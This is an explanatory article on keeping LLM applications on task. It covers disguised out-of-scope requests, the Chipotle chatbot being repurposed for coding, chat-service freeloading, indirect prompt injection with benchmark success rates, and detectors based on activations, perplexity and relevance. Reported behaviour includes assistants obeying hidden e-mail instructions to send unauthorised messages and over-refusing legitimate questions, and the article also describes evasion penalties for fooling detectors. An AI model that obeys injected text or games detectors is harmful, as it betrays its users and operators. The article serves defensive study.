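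Assistants were also less likely to refuse a disguised question once they had already answered one. The refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% for a human-resources assistant based on Llama-3.3, and from 94.9% to 69.5% for Qwen-3 (30B). An operator could at least remove the user's advantage by ending the conversation after detecting a breach.

### Reminding the model of its job

The researchers tried two remedies that add text after the user's message and need no training. One instructs the model to restate the request as the simplest possible question and then decide whether to answer. The other instructs it to set the message aside, return to the system prompt and decide from there. In each cell below, the first number is the share of in-scope requests accepted and the second is the share of disguised requests refused.

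| Model | No remedy | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% / 4.2% | 91.4% / 37.1% | 98.3% / 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 84.6% / 24.0% | 88.6% / 73.3% | 86.2% / 96.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% / 18.2% | 92.7% / 19.5% | 37.1% / 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% / 63.4% | 98.4% / 74.5% | 98.2% / 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% / 37.3% | 81.9% / 70.6% | 56.6% / 93.8% |

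For Llama-3.3, the reminder to return to the system prompt is an improvement with almost no downside. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reminder would be unusable in a shop, because the assistant would turn away 43% of legitimate questions. These numbers come from the same disguised requests as before, which nobody had rewritten to get around the reminder. A user who learned of it could try to write a message that anticipates it.

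Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of in-scope and off-topic questions lowered the combined score of both models tested. Gemma-3 (27B) fell from 63.8 to 58.2, and Qwen-3 (4B) fell from 50.9 to 8.9. After fine-tuning, Qwen-3 refused 2.9% of plain off-topic questions, down from 59.6%.

### Chipotle's support chatbot

The best-known case involves Pepper, the American restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot. Chipotle (2022) says that customers can choose from frequently asked questions or ask their own and get a quick response. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers discovered in March 2026 that Pepper would also answer complex coding questions and write Python.

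Two of them also gave other programs access to the model. Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicates with the servers behind it and published software for using the same connection. Rob Dezendorf then attached that software to OpenCode, an open-source programming assistant, and called the result ChipotlAI Max. Typing a coding question into the chat window is only out-of-scope use, but their software also opened a route to the model that Chipotle hadn't offered.

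Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product so that the connection no longer worked, which is fairly good evidence that it had worked before. Soltan's software was an interface to whatever model Pepper already used, although the article describes it as a new, production-ready language model. It is unclear which model Pepper used, because the article names only Amelia, the conversation software on which Pepper runs. The article gives no measurements of the quality of the code, the number of requests or the cost to Chipotle. ChipotlAI Max had 824 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but people can star a project without using it.

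Dezendorf also published a guide to doing the same with other companies' chatbots, including Home Depot's and Expedia's. The article doesn't report that any of those attempts succeeded. Chipotle had not sued him when the article was published, and the article quotes no statement from the company.

### Free chat services behind another interface

Software of this kind has become common, though most of it has little to do with support chatbots. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied projects that take the free access a provider offers through its own website or program and present it to other software as a general-purpose service. The study found 513 open-source projects containing 1,588 inference paths, or routes in the code from an incoming request to a provider's model and back. The paths lead to 64 services, including Pepper.

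Developers created 477 of the 513 projects (93.0%) in 2026. The number created each month rose from 41 in July to 91 in September, then fell to 84 in October. Growth this large is probably real, but a snapshot exaggerates it somewhat if older projects have disappeared from GitHub. Many projects are copies or experiments. In 283 projects, some of the code history is older than the project itself. The median project had one star, and ten projects had 89.0% of all stars.

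The researchers used an AI coding tool to help select the projects based on their source code, then checked all 510 selections and 100 of the rejections by hand. They removed three selections and found that two of the rejections belonged in the set. If those 100 are typical of the roughly 4,500 rejected projects, the search missed about 90. The counts cover published code and don't measure traffic, so a project in the set may have thousands of users or none.

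Much of this is unauthorised access to general chat services rather than use for a different task. Just over half of the projects (264) use the web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT, and many others use programming assistants. ChatGPT is meant to answer coding questions, so a user who sends it one by an unofficial route breaks the conditions of access but doesn't change the task. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, sharing accounts or passing the service on to others.

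A detector for off-topic text would not flag these requests, so the provider has to examine accounts and patterns of use instead. The 304 paths that select or rotate accounts make this harder.

### Whether a harmless answer is a failure

It is reasonable to doubt that an off-topic answer is a security problem. A furniture chatbot that explains a sorting function has revealed no secrets and helped nobody do harm, and the customer could have asked a free chat service instead. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo about the Chipotle case, compared using the chatbot this way to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. He and the other legal experts thought a violation of the main American computer-crime law highly unlikely, because Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, is open to the public. Strict refusal also blocks some legitimate requests. In Lei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini resisted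 disguised requests well but refused more than a third of the legitimate ones.

Operators can answer that they pay for the computing, although a single customer adds very little to the bill. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.60 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-4o mini in 2024, so a Python answer of 500 tokens would cost three hundredths of a cent. A programming assistant is more expensive because it may send long files with every request. At their input price of $0.15 per million tokens, 10,000 requests of 50,000 tokens each would cost $75, and larger models cost more. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that Chipotle's costs weren't meaningfully affected. That is plausible for a short-lived prank, but it wouldn't be true of a chatbot that thousands of programmers used every day. Such traffic could also slow the service for real customers.

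Liability is a weaker reason for keeping chatbots on topic than it first appears. Lei and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour what its chatbot had told a customer. The case shows that a company can be bound by its chatbot's wrong answer, but the customer had asked about the airline's own bereavement fares, so keeping the chatbot on topic would not have prevented the error. An off-topic answer creates a similar risk only if somebody relies on it, for instance when a shop's chatbot gives advice about medicines.

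Lei and colleagues also argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this is a sign its other safeguards may fail. Results from the GPT Store are evidence against a simple version of that claim. Of 50 applications tested there, 49 worked across 15 or more categories, yet none did a harmful task when asked plainly. However, many of those applications may have had no stated limits to disobey. A better test would send harmful requests to applications that do have stated limits, and compare the responses of those that keep to their limits with the responses of those that don't.

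Compliance is the strongest reason for some operators to keep an application to its intended task, but it hardly matters to others. Lei and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and guidance from the American standards institute NIST as treating operation outside the intended scope as a risk. In their example, a bank's assistant may explain how to activate a card but must not recommend an investment. A customer who asks for a recommendation isn't doing anything harmful, but the bank may need a licence to give one and a record of the advice. A furniture shop has no comparable reason to worry if its assistant writes a sorting function, and it may decide that writing a few stray programs costs less than turning away customers.

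## Hidden instructions that replace the assigned task

A customer may deliberately get a furniture shop's chatbot to write Python, but a third party can also divert a model whose user wants only the assigned task. The attacker puts instructions into a web page, an e-mail or a file that an application may later pass to a language model as material to work on. For example, if an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's e-mail, instructions hidden in one message could make it send a profit forecast to a stranger.

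### Why the model has no line between instructions and data

An application joins outside text to the system prompt in one sequence of tokens, as it does with a customer's message. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, therefore treats these attacks as a structural feature rather than a fixable bug. The model can infer which text has authority only from its wording, its position and any markers around it, and an attacker can imitate all of these.

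*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) contrasts language models with operating systems that never allow a region of memory to be both writable and executable. Language models have no equivalent rule separating data from instructions. Training them to rank retrieved text below the user's request makes them less likely to follow an instruction in a document, but doesn't prevent it. A model also can't skip such instructions, because it may need to read them to answer the user, for example when the user asks which tasks an e-mail assigns to them.

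### From goal hijacking to indirect injection

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They studied two attacks, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes goal hijacking as redirecting the model from its original objective to the attacker's, and prompt leaking as getting the model to reveal its system prompt. In the survey's examples, the attacker types into the application's input field, much as a user who wants out-of-scope work would.

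*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, without needing access to the application. The attacker can place the text on a page that a search will find, send it by e-mail, hide it in shared code or trick a user into pasting it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on an open web page affected the model even if the user couldn't see them. They warned that such instructions could make a model leak private data, misreport its sources or send the same instructions on to other people's assistants. They noted that the attack takes less technical skill than most attacks on machine-learning models.

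### A target task and an injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe a task as an instruction *s* together with data *x*. The user's target task is (s_t, x_t), and the attacker's injected task is (s_e, x_e). Without an attack, the model *f* returns f(s_t ⊕ x_t), where ⊕ means joining two texts. The attacker can't change s_t, but replaces x_t with compromised data

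x̃ = A(x_t, s_e, x_e)

where A is the attacker's method of combining the pieces. By their definition, a prompt injection modifies the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a museum's web page. The target instruction is the request for a summary, and the target data is the page. Somebody has added a line to the page that asks for a French translation of the sentence "The museum is closed on Mondays". The injected instruction is the request to translate, and the injected data is the sentence about Mondays. In the simplest attack, A just joins the three texts, so the model receives

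s_t ⊕ x_t ⊕ s_e ⊕ x_e

If it replies "Le musée est fermé le lundi", the injected task has displaced the summary.

Liu and colleagues score attacks with three measures. The first, performance under no attacks, is the model's score on a task it receives directly. The attack success value is its score on the injected task when that task is hidden in the data. The matching rate compares the model's reply under attack with its reply when it receives the injected task directly. For example, a model might translate 90 of 100 sentences correctly when asked directly and 72 when the request is hidden in a web page. Its attack success value is then 0.72. If it also gives the same wrong translation both times for four other sentences, the matching rate is 0.76. The matching rate therefore also counts hijacks that succeeded even though the model translated badly.

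The experiments covered five ways of combining the texts on ten models, with seven tasks each used as both the target and the injected task. Even the simplest method had an average attack success value of 0.62 on GPT-4. The strongest method averaged 0.62 over all ten models, with a matching rate of 0.78. Larger models tended to be easier to hijack (a correlation of 0.63), but ten models are too few to establish a trend.

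The words "instead of" make the definition slightly too narrow. An assistant that summarises the page and also translates the sentence has still followed a stranger's instruction, and the user may be less likely to notice because they received the summary.

### Four differences from adversarial reprogramming

| | Adversarial reprogramming | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | The attacker submits every input | The attacker writes the hidden text, and a user or application unknowingly passes it on |
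| Whether it is optimised | Yes, with gradients or many queries | Usually handwritten, though some researchers optimise the wording |
| Who receives the output | The attacker, who converts it into an answer | The user, or anyone the model's tools can contact |
| Whose interest it harms | Mainly the operator's | Mainly the user's, and sometimes other people's |

The attacker often cannot see whether the attack worked. Someone who sends an e-mail with hidden instructions may never learn what the assistant did with it, whereas a reprogrammer can measure the loss after every query.

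Blocking the account that submitted the input may stop a reprogrammer, but after an injection it would punish the victim, so the operator needs to trace the document that carried the hidden instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends logging where each retrieved text came from, how recent it is and a hash of its content (a short code that changes if the text changes). The operator can then find documents that repeatedly appear alongside safety violations.

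### Reading task drift from activations

Abdelnabi and colleagues use the term task drift for any departure from the user's instructions that outside text causes, even a harmless one. Checking whether the reply is a valid answer to the assigned task can detect some drift. It would catch a French sentence in place of a summary, but not a summary that the hidden text had made misleading.

Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and the list for the last token can reflect everything before it. The procedure has four steps:

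1. Give the model the user's task alone, and record the last token's activations in one layer.
2. Give it the same task together with the outside text, and record them again.
3. Subtract the first list from the second.
4. Pass the difference to a linear classifier, which flags the text if its score is high enough.

In symbols, with *a* for the activations, *w* for the classifier's weights and *b* for a constant,

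Δ = a(task and text) − a(task)

score = w·Δ + b

The subtraction removes what the user's task alone would contribute to the score, so one classifier can work for many tasks. In most experiments the researchers also wrapped the input in a prompt, in which they asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. The model never writes the list. The prompt is meant to make the activations reflect the instructions more strongly, although early trials on one model worked as well without it.

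The classifier's training data consisted of paragraphs from a public question-answering collection, some with extra tasks inserted at the beginning, middle or end. The inserted tasks were ordinary requests, such as trivia questions. The test data also included longer documents and kinds of injected task absent from training: programming requests, malicious questions and jailbreaks. The whole dataset has more than 500,000 examples.

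The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer gave an AUC between 0.994 and 0.999. This is strong evidence that the method recognises more than the attack types it was trained on. But AUC doesn't determine how many false alarms an operator would get. If 1% of clean texts scored higher than every poisoned one and the other 99% scored lower than every poisoned one, the AUC would be 0.99, yet any threshold that flagged fewer than 1% of clean texts would catch no attacks.

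In case the classifier was only detecting a change of subject, the researchers also inserted a second question about the same paragraph. The AUC was still 0.999 in the middle layers of a small model, Phi-3. It was equally high when both tasks were translations into different languages, but the paper gives identical figures for the two tests in all five layers, so one set may be a copying error. In a harder test, the clean texts contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but as a natural part of the prose. The classifier was then little better than chance in early layers, but its AUC reached 0.997 in a later layer.

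The researchers remain unsure what the activations capture. In another experiment, they asked a model to summarise 1,000 chat conversations, which are full of requests that the summariser should ignore. A second detector, which measures how far the activations move, gave these conversations an average distance of 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean texts and 1.57 for poisoned ones. When the researchers firmly told the model in the prompt to ignore requests in the conversations, the distance fell to 0.54. The signal seems to depend on whether the model treats a passage as addressed to it. Distances were similar for injected tasks that the model carried out and those it didn't, so they don't predict whether the model will obey.

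### Human attackers and unfamiliar data

The method did fairly well against people who were trying to beat it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, report on a contest in which 839 participants tried to make an e-mail assistant send an unauthorised message. The participants knew in general how the defences worked. Afterwards the organisers ran each detector on all attacks that had made the assistant use its e-mail tool:

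| Detector | First phase (25,323 attacks) | Second phase (3,688 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, two versions | 60.4% and 67.8% | 42.5% and 48.7% |
| Activation differences, Phi-3 14B | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Activation differences, Phi-4 14B | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Activation differences, Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| A language model asked to judge the e-mail | 99.4% | 96.5% |

None of the detectors in the table flagged a clean synthetic e-mail at these settings. If the organisers used the same 300 e-mails as for calibration, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. The detection rates may also be too high, because participants wrote many of the attacks to evade other defences. In one scenario, GPT-4o mini was the assistant and the attacker also had to extract a profit forecast from another e-mail. Of the teams that faced the activation detector in that scenario,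 44% eventually beat it, compared with 60% for the text classifier and 32% for the language-model judge.

In the 2024 study, the AUC fell to 0.934 on unfamiliar data, a private collection of about 13,000 examples that included long documents, several languages and subtler injections. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested activation classifiers on whole datasets left out of training one at a time. With Llama-3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same 18 datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Another classifier identified which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector can learn to recognize datasets instead of attacks. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, says the 2024 study left this problem unexamined. This criticism is only partly fair, because the study's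 test data did include new sources of documents and injected tasks, although the researchers had assembled them in the same way. Fomin's classifiers also read a single set of activations rather than the difference between two, and still did better than text-based guards on indirect attacks.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that activation classifiers for malicious requests rely on trigger words and instruction-like phrasing rather than meaning. This is a serious fault in a detector of harmful intent. It matters less for task drift, where the detector should find instructions in the wrong place. But a detector that depends on phrasing could still miss an instruction written as a polite remark.

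Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the input and read the activations after it. This raised the AUC on datasets left out of training by up to about four points, even when the classes had the meaningless names A and B, though the gain was small on one of the three models. They describe the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate as similar to another study's 43%, which is much weaker performance than an AUC above 0.9 suggests.

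*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) detects injections from the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, which shifts from the user's task towards the injected text. *DriftNet* (2026) examines an agent's whole run, including what it did after reading the injected text. It caught 98.5% of 775 successful hijacks, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used surface features. The difference was largest for partial hijacks, at 98.6% against 11.1%. The test tasks were new but came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so a test like Fomin's could give lower figures.

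### How often hidden instructions still work

Models have become harder to hijack, but how much harder depends on the attacks used to test them. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on models that the contest had not included. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. On earlier benchmarks, which mostly use fixed templates, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

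A later version of the paper reports results for 500 new attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote based on techniques from the contest. They succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who sent 100 e-mails would have an 87% chance of at least one hijack, assuming each e-mail's chance of success is independent.

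Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured the effect of an attacker's persistence on an e-mail assistant. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. An automated attacker that adapted the context to make the request seem appropriate succeeded 96.7% of the time.

### When outside text should change what the model does

In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues argued that a model should never treat data as executable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian now argue that this rule is inadequate, because a useful agent often has to act on what it reads. Their example is an e-mail requesting a travel refund that the head of department has supposedly approved. The agent should act on the request if the approval is real, so a defence that ignores everything in the e-mail would block legitimate refunds.

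One test used pairs of ordinary business e-mails that differed in one clause. One e-mail in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other did not. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a text classifier from Meta, could hardly tell the two kinds apart, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 (0.5 is chance). But many of the e-mails without the claim also invited a reply, so the result shows that the classifiers can't recognise an unfounded claim of authority. It doesn't show whether they can distinguish injections from harmless mail.

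When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3 70B sent a reply to about half of the e-mails, whether or not they claimed authority. A version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection did so for 85% of the neutral e-mails and 88% of those that claimed authority. Neither model had sent anything in response to the contest's attacks, so their resistance to familiar attacks did not carry over to these more ordinary requests.

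The same e-mail can justify a reply for one user and not for another, depending on what each asked the assistant to do. A classifier that reads only the e-mail can't distinguish the two cases. A detector based on activation differences also uses the user's task, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test one.

They also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. A false claim of approval can be worded exactly like a true one, and the agent has no evidence to tell them apart. The argument is convincing for an agent that has only the text. An assistant that can look up the approval in the company's own records has better evidence, if the attacker can't also write to those records.

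## Judging each input on its own

A stateless detector keeps no record of earlier inputs, so it needs little storage, and it can flag an input before the model answers. Most stateless detectors test for one of three things: whether the input differs from normal data, whether it is unlikely as language, or whether it is irrelevant to the application's task. (The method that compares a model's activations with and without outside text is stateless too, but it needs access to the model's internals.)

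### Inputs unlike normal data

An out-of-distribution test scores how typical an input is of the data a model normally handles, and flags the input if the score is too low. One version, kernel density estimation, uses the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Write h(x) for those numbers when the input is *x*. If the network gives *x* the label *t*, the score is

K(x) = average of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ) over all training pictures *s* with label *t*

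where σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is high if many training pictures with the same label lie close to *x*, and almost zero if none does. Another version runs the network about 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off, and flags inputs for which the answers vary a lot.

Much of the early work on such tests was about adversarial examples. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that these inputs must come from a different distribution than the training data, because otherwise a classifier would classify them correctly. A statistical test should therefore detect the difference if it has enough samples. In their experiments, 50 adversarial inputs were often enough.

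This argument doesn't guarantee a usable detector. The difference could be too small to find with a practical number of samples, and even a clear difference between two groups may not be enough to tell which group a single input came from. Because of the second problem, Grosse and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra output class for adversarial examples, which can classify inputs one at a time. The extra class caught more than 80% of adversarial examples on two of three datasets. On the third it caught few, but attackers had to alter the inputs considerably more.

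Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including these two, and defeated them all with a stronger attack. They also varied how much the attacker knew. The statistical test could not tell 100 altered MNIST digits from natural ones, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. The extra class still caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker with full access to the defended network succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than without the defence. An attacker who trained a surrogate with the same defence, on different data, succeeded 98% of the time. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that their approach is vulnerable to attacks of this kind, but add that they take more computation.

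Carlini and Wagner beat the density test by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss:

max( −log K(x) − ε, 0 )

They set ε so that the penalty disappears once the altered image looks more typical than half the training data. On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the size of the changes, enough that people could begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, they didn't need the penalty because 80% of the adversarial images already scored as more typical than the originals.

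A detector can also work for a reason that has little to do with attacks. One of the ten detected altered MNIST digits from the pixels at the edge of the picture, rather than from the statistical structure it seemed to use. Those pixels are almost always black in MNIST, and the attack had slightly brightened them. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) later showed that an improved version of the statistical test does separate natural from adversarial data. This supports the claim that the two populations differ, but the test compares sets of inputs, so it doesn't show that single adversarial inputs can be recognised.

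Adversarial programs should be easier to detect than adversarial examples if the attacker makes no effort to hide them. Measuring how sharply neighbouring pixels differ might be enough to flag a large frame of static. The operator would have to check how many legitimate uploads, such as screenshots and drawings, this measure would also flag. A program hidden in an ordinary photograph, as Elsayed and colleagues did, need not look abnormal.

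An attacker with white-box access to both the network and the detector could also add Carlini and Wagner's penalty to the loss for the frame:

−log p( L(y) | X_adv ) + λ‖W‖² + c · max( −log K(X_adv) − ε, 0 )

where *c* sets how much weight evasion gets. This is a harder problem than theirs, because one pattern has to pass the detector with every item the attacker submits, whereas they could adjust each image separately. The attacker would probably lose some accuracy on the new task, but their experiments can't show how much, since they covered only adversarial examples.

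### Text that is unlikely as language

The usual measure of how unlikely a text is as language is perplexity. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(x_i | earlier tokens) )

Suppose the four tokens of a short message have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 0.001 to the power −1/4, or 5.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens. If the last token has a probability of 0.00001 instead, the perplexity is 56. In a message of 40 tokens, the same change to one token's probability would raise the perplexity by only 26%.

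Short texts are easy to misjudge. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", whose perplexity under GPT-2 rises from 137 to 1,045 when a typing error changes it to "This film is goodd".

That second number is above the threshold of about 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found best for catching attacks in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They studied jailbreaks made by an optimiser, which appends odd tokens to a harmful request until the model complies. Nearly 90% of their 1,407 examples had a perplexity above 1,000. However, some legitimate prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

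Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length because the attacks were long, while the legitimate prompts with the highest perplexity were short. In the test set, it caught 355 of 359 optimised attacks, not counting ten prompts whose suffix was only the optimiser's starting string of exclamation marks. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Later evaluations found the same division and showed that optimised attacks can become more fluent. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) examines a filter that scores a text in separate windows, so that a long normal passage can't hide a short strange one. It reports that attacks also optimised for low perplexity almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. According to Alon and Kamfonas, the filter in that study rejected about 7% of harmless prompts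 on average.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produced readable instructions. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 fluent jailbreak test records that came from 100 prompts.

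Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point where an optimised suffix begins. They use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, rather than the probability of the actual token. The system prompt provides a baseline, and the detector adds up departures from it, token by token, until the total crosses a threshold. On 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to control for perplexity, it beat the best windowed filter on all six models tested, with an AUC of 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B. The method still depends on the suffix changing the model's uncertainty.

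Out-of-scope requests are usually written in ordinary language, so a perplexity threshold may miss them. "Write a Python function that sorts a list of names" may well have lower perplexity than a legitimate message to a shop's assistant, such as "Wher is my order KX-20931-B". In that case, any threshold strict enough to flag the programming request would also flag the customer's message. Perplexity is better suited to detecting the computed word substitutions in the work on reprogramming text classifiers, which produce strings that nobody would write.

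Calculating the perplexity of a request given the system prompt helps little, because only the first few tokens of an off-topic request are surprising. A question about Python is unexpected after a description of a furniture shop, but after the words "Write a Python function", the remaining tokens are about as predictable as they would be anywhere. If the system prompt makes the first four tokens of a 40-token request ten times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged, the perplexity rises by 26%, as in the earlier example. An unusual product name could have a larger effect.

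### Requests that are irrelevant to the task

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained a classifier to detect off-topic messages, which they define as messages irrelevant to the domain or scope that the system prompt specifies. A request for Python code is off-topic for a chatbot that explains healthcare policy but on-topic for a programming tutor, so the classifier takes both the system prompt *S* and the user's message *U* as input. It calculates the probability that *U* is off-topic, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to act.

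Such a classifier needs examples, but an operator has no real messages before launch. Chua and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, with roughly equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages for each system prompt. They varied the subject, style and length, added random seed words for variety, and included awkward cases such as very short messages and messages in several languages.

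They fine-tuned two small models on such pairs. The cross-encoder processes the system prompt and the message as one joined text, so it can compare them word by word from the first layer. The bi-encoder first processes them separately, then compares the results in added layers. The table shows how well these and some simpler methods did on 17,201 synthetic pairs. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are off-topic, and recall is the share of off-topic messages that the method flags.

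| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic messages | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Cosine similarity is the simplest of these methods. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are. With the threshold that Chua and colleagues chose, this method missed 58% of the off-topic messages. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the method's AUC was 0.89, so a different threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. However, a message can be relevant without being similar to the system prompt. For example, "It arrived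 with a scratch" shares few words with a shop's system prompt, but it is the kind of message the chatbot is meant to handle.

The score of 0.99 probably overstates how well the cross-encoder would do in practice. The same model wrote the training and test messages, and the paper describes a set of about 17,000 pairs both as training and validation data and as the held-out test set, so it is unclear how separate the two were. A set of 29,635 pairs written by another model, Llama 3.1 405B, is a better test. The cross-encoder still did well on it, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.94.

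Chua and colleagues also paired prompts from collections of harmful requests with random system prompts from their own data. On JailbreakBench, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, recall was 0.68 for the cross-encoder and 0.82 for the bi-encoder. On HarmBench, recall was 0.83 for the cross-encoder and 0.99 for the bi-encoder. The bi-encoder did better on all four outside collections, so the cross-encoder's lead on synthetic data is a poor reason to choose it.

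The JailbreakBench results are hard to interpret as a test of relevance because a harmless prompt can also be off-topic, such as a prompt about cooking sent to a randomly chosen healthcare chatbot. If the researchers kept the benchmark's own labels, correctly flagging that prompt would have counted as a false positive and lowered the classifier's precision.

None of these collections contains requests rewritten to fit a particular assistant's job. When Lei and colleagues disguised exam questions this way, most of the assistants they tested refused far fewer of them. The disguise might also fool a relevance classifier by adding words that make a message look relevant.

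### Similar detectors, and safety filters

Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, studied a system that sends questions about law, finance or health to a model specialised in that domain and rejects all other questions. One of their methods, WideMLP, is a small neural network that uses the words in a question but ignores their order. It estimates a separate probability for each of the three domains and rejects the question if all three are below a threshold.

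They tested the methods on questions from the three domains and on seven collections of text from outside them:

| Method | Legitimate questions routed correctly | Outside text rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.90 | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to choose | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 90.0% | 42.5% |

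Raising WideMLP's threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 let the system reject 18 percentage points more of the outside text, but its performance on legitimate questions fell by nine points. Embedding similarity again did badly. Llama had the best balance but took about 63 milliseconds for a single question, compared with under 4 for WideMLP.

Five of the seven outside collections consist of toxic or hateful text, which few people would send to a shop's chatbot to get free work done. The other two, a set of general questions from the web and 128 questions about machine learning, are more relevant. Llama rejected 90.6% of the general questions but only 46.1% of the machine learning questions. WideMLP, at its strictest threshold, rejected 99.2% and 93.8%. A small classifier trained only on its own domains may therefore reject technical questions that a language model accepts as reasonable. But it needs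 training examples for each domain, whereas Chua and colleagues' classifier can take a new system prompt without retraining.

The safety filters that many operators already run cannot replace a relevance classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes an input filter that labels each prompt safe or unsafe and scores it for each category of harm. A request for a sorting function is safe and should pass such a filter, even when the deployed model is meant for something else. In Šléher and colleagues' tests, the safety model Llama Guard 3 (8B) flagged 93.3% of one collection of hate speech, 0.1% of the general web questions and none of the questions about machine learning.

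### How many flags are wrong

About half the messages in Chua and colleagues' test data were off-topic. The share is presumably much smaller for a real shop's chatbot, so more of the detector's flags would be false alarms.

Given 100 off-topic and 100 on-topic messages, a recall of 0.99 means the classifier flags 99 of the off-topic ones. A precision of 0.99 means those 99 are 99% of all flags, so the classifier also flags one on-topic message. The false positive rate is therefore about 1%.

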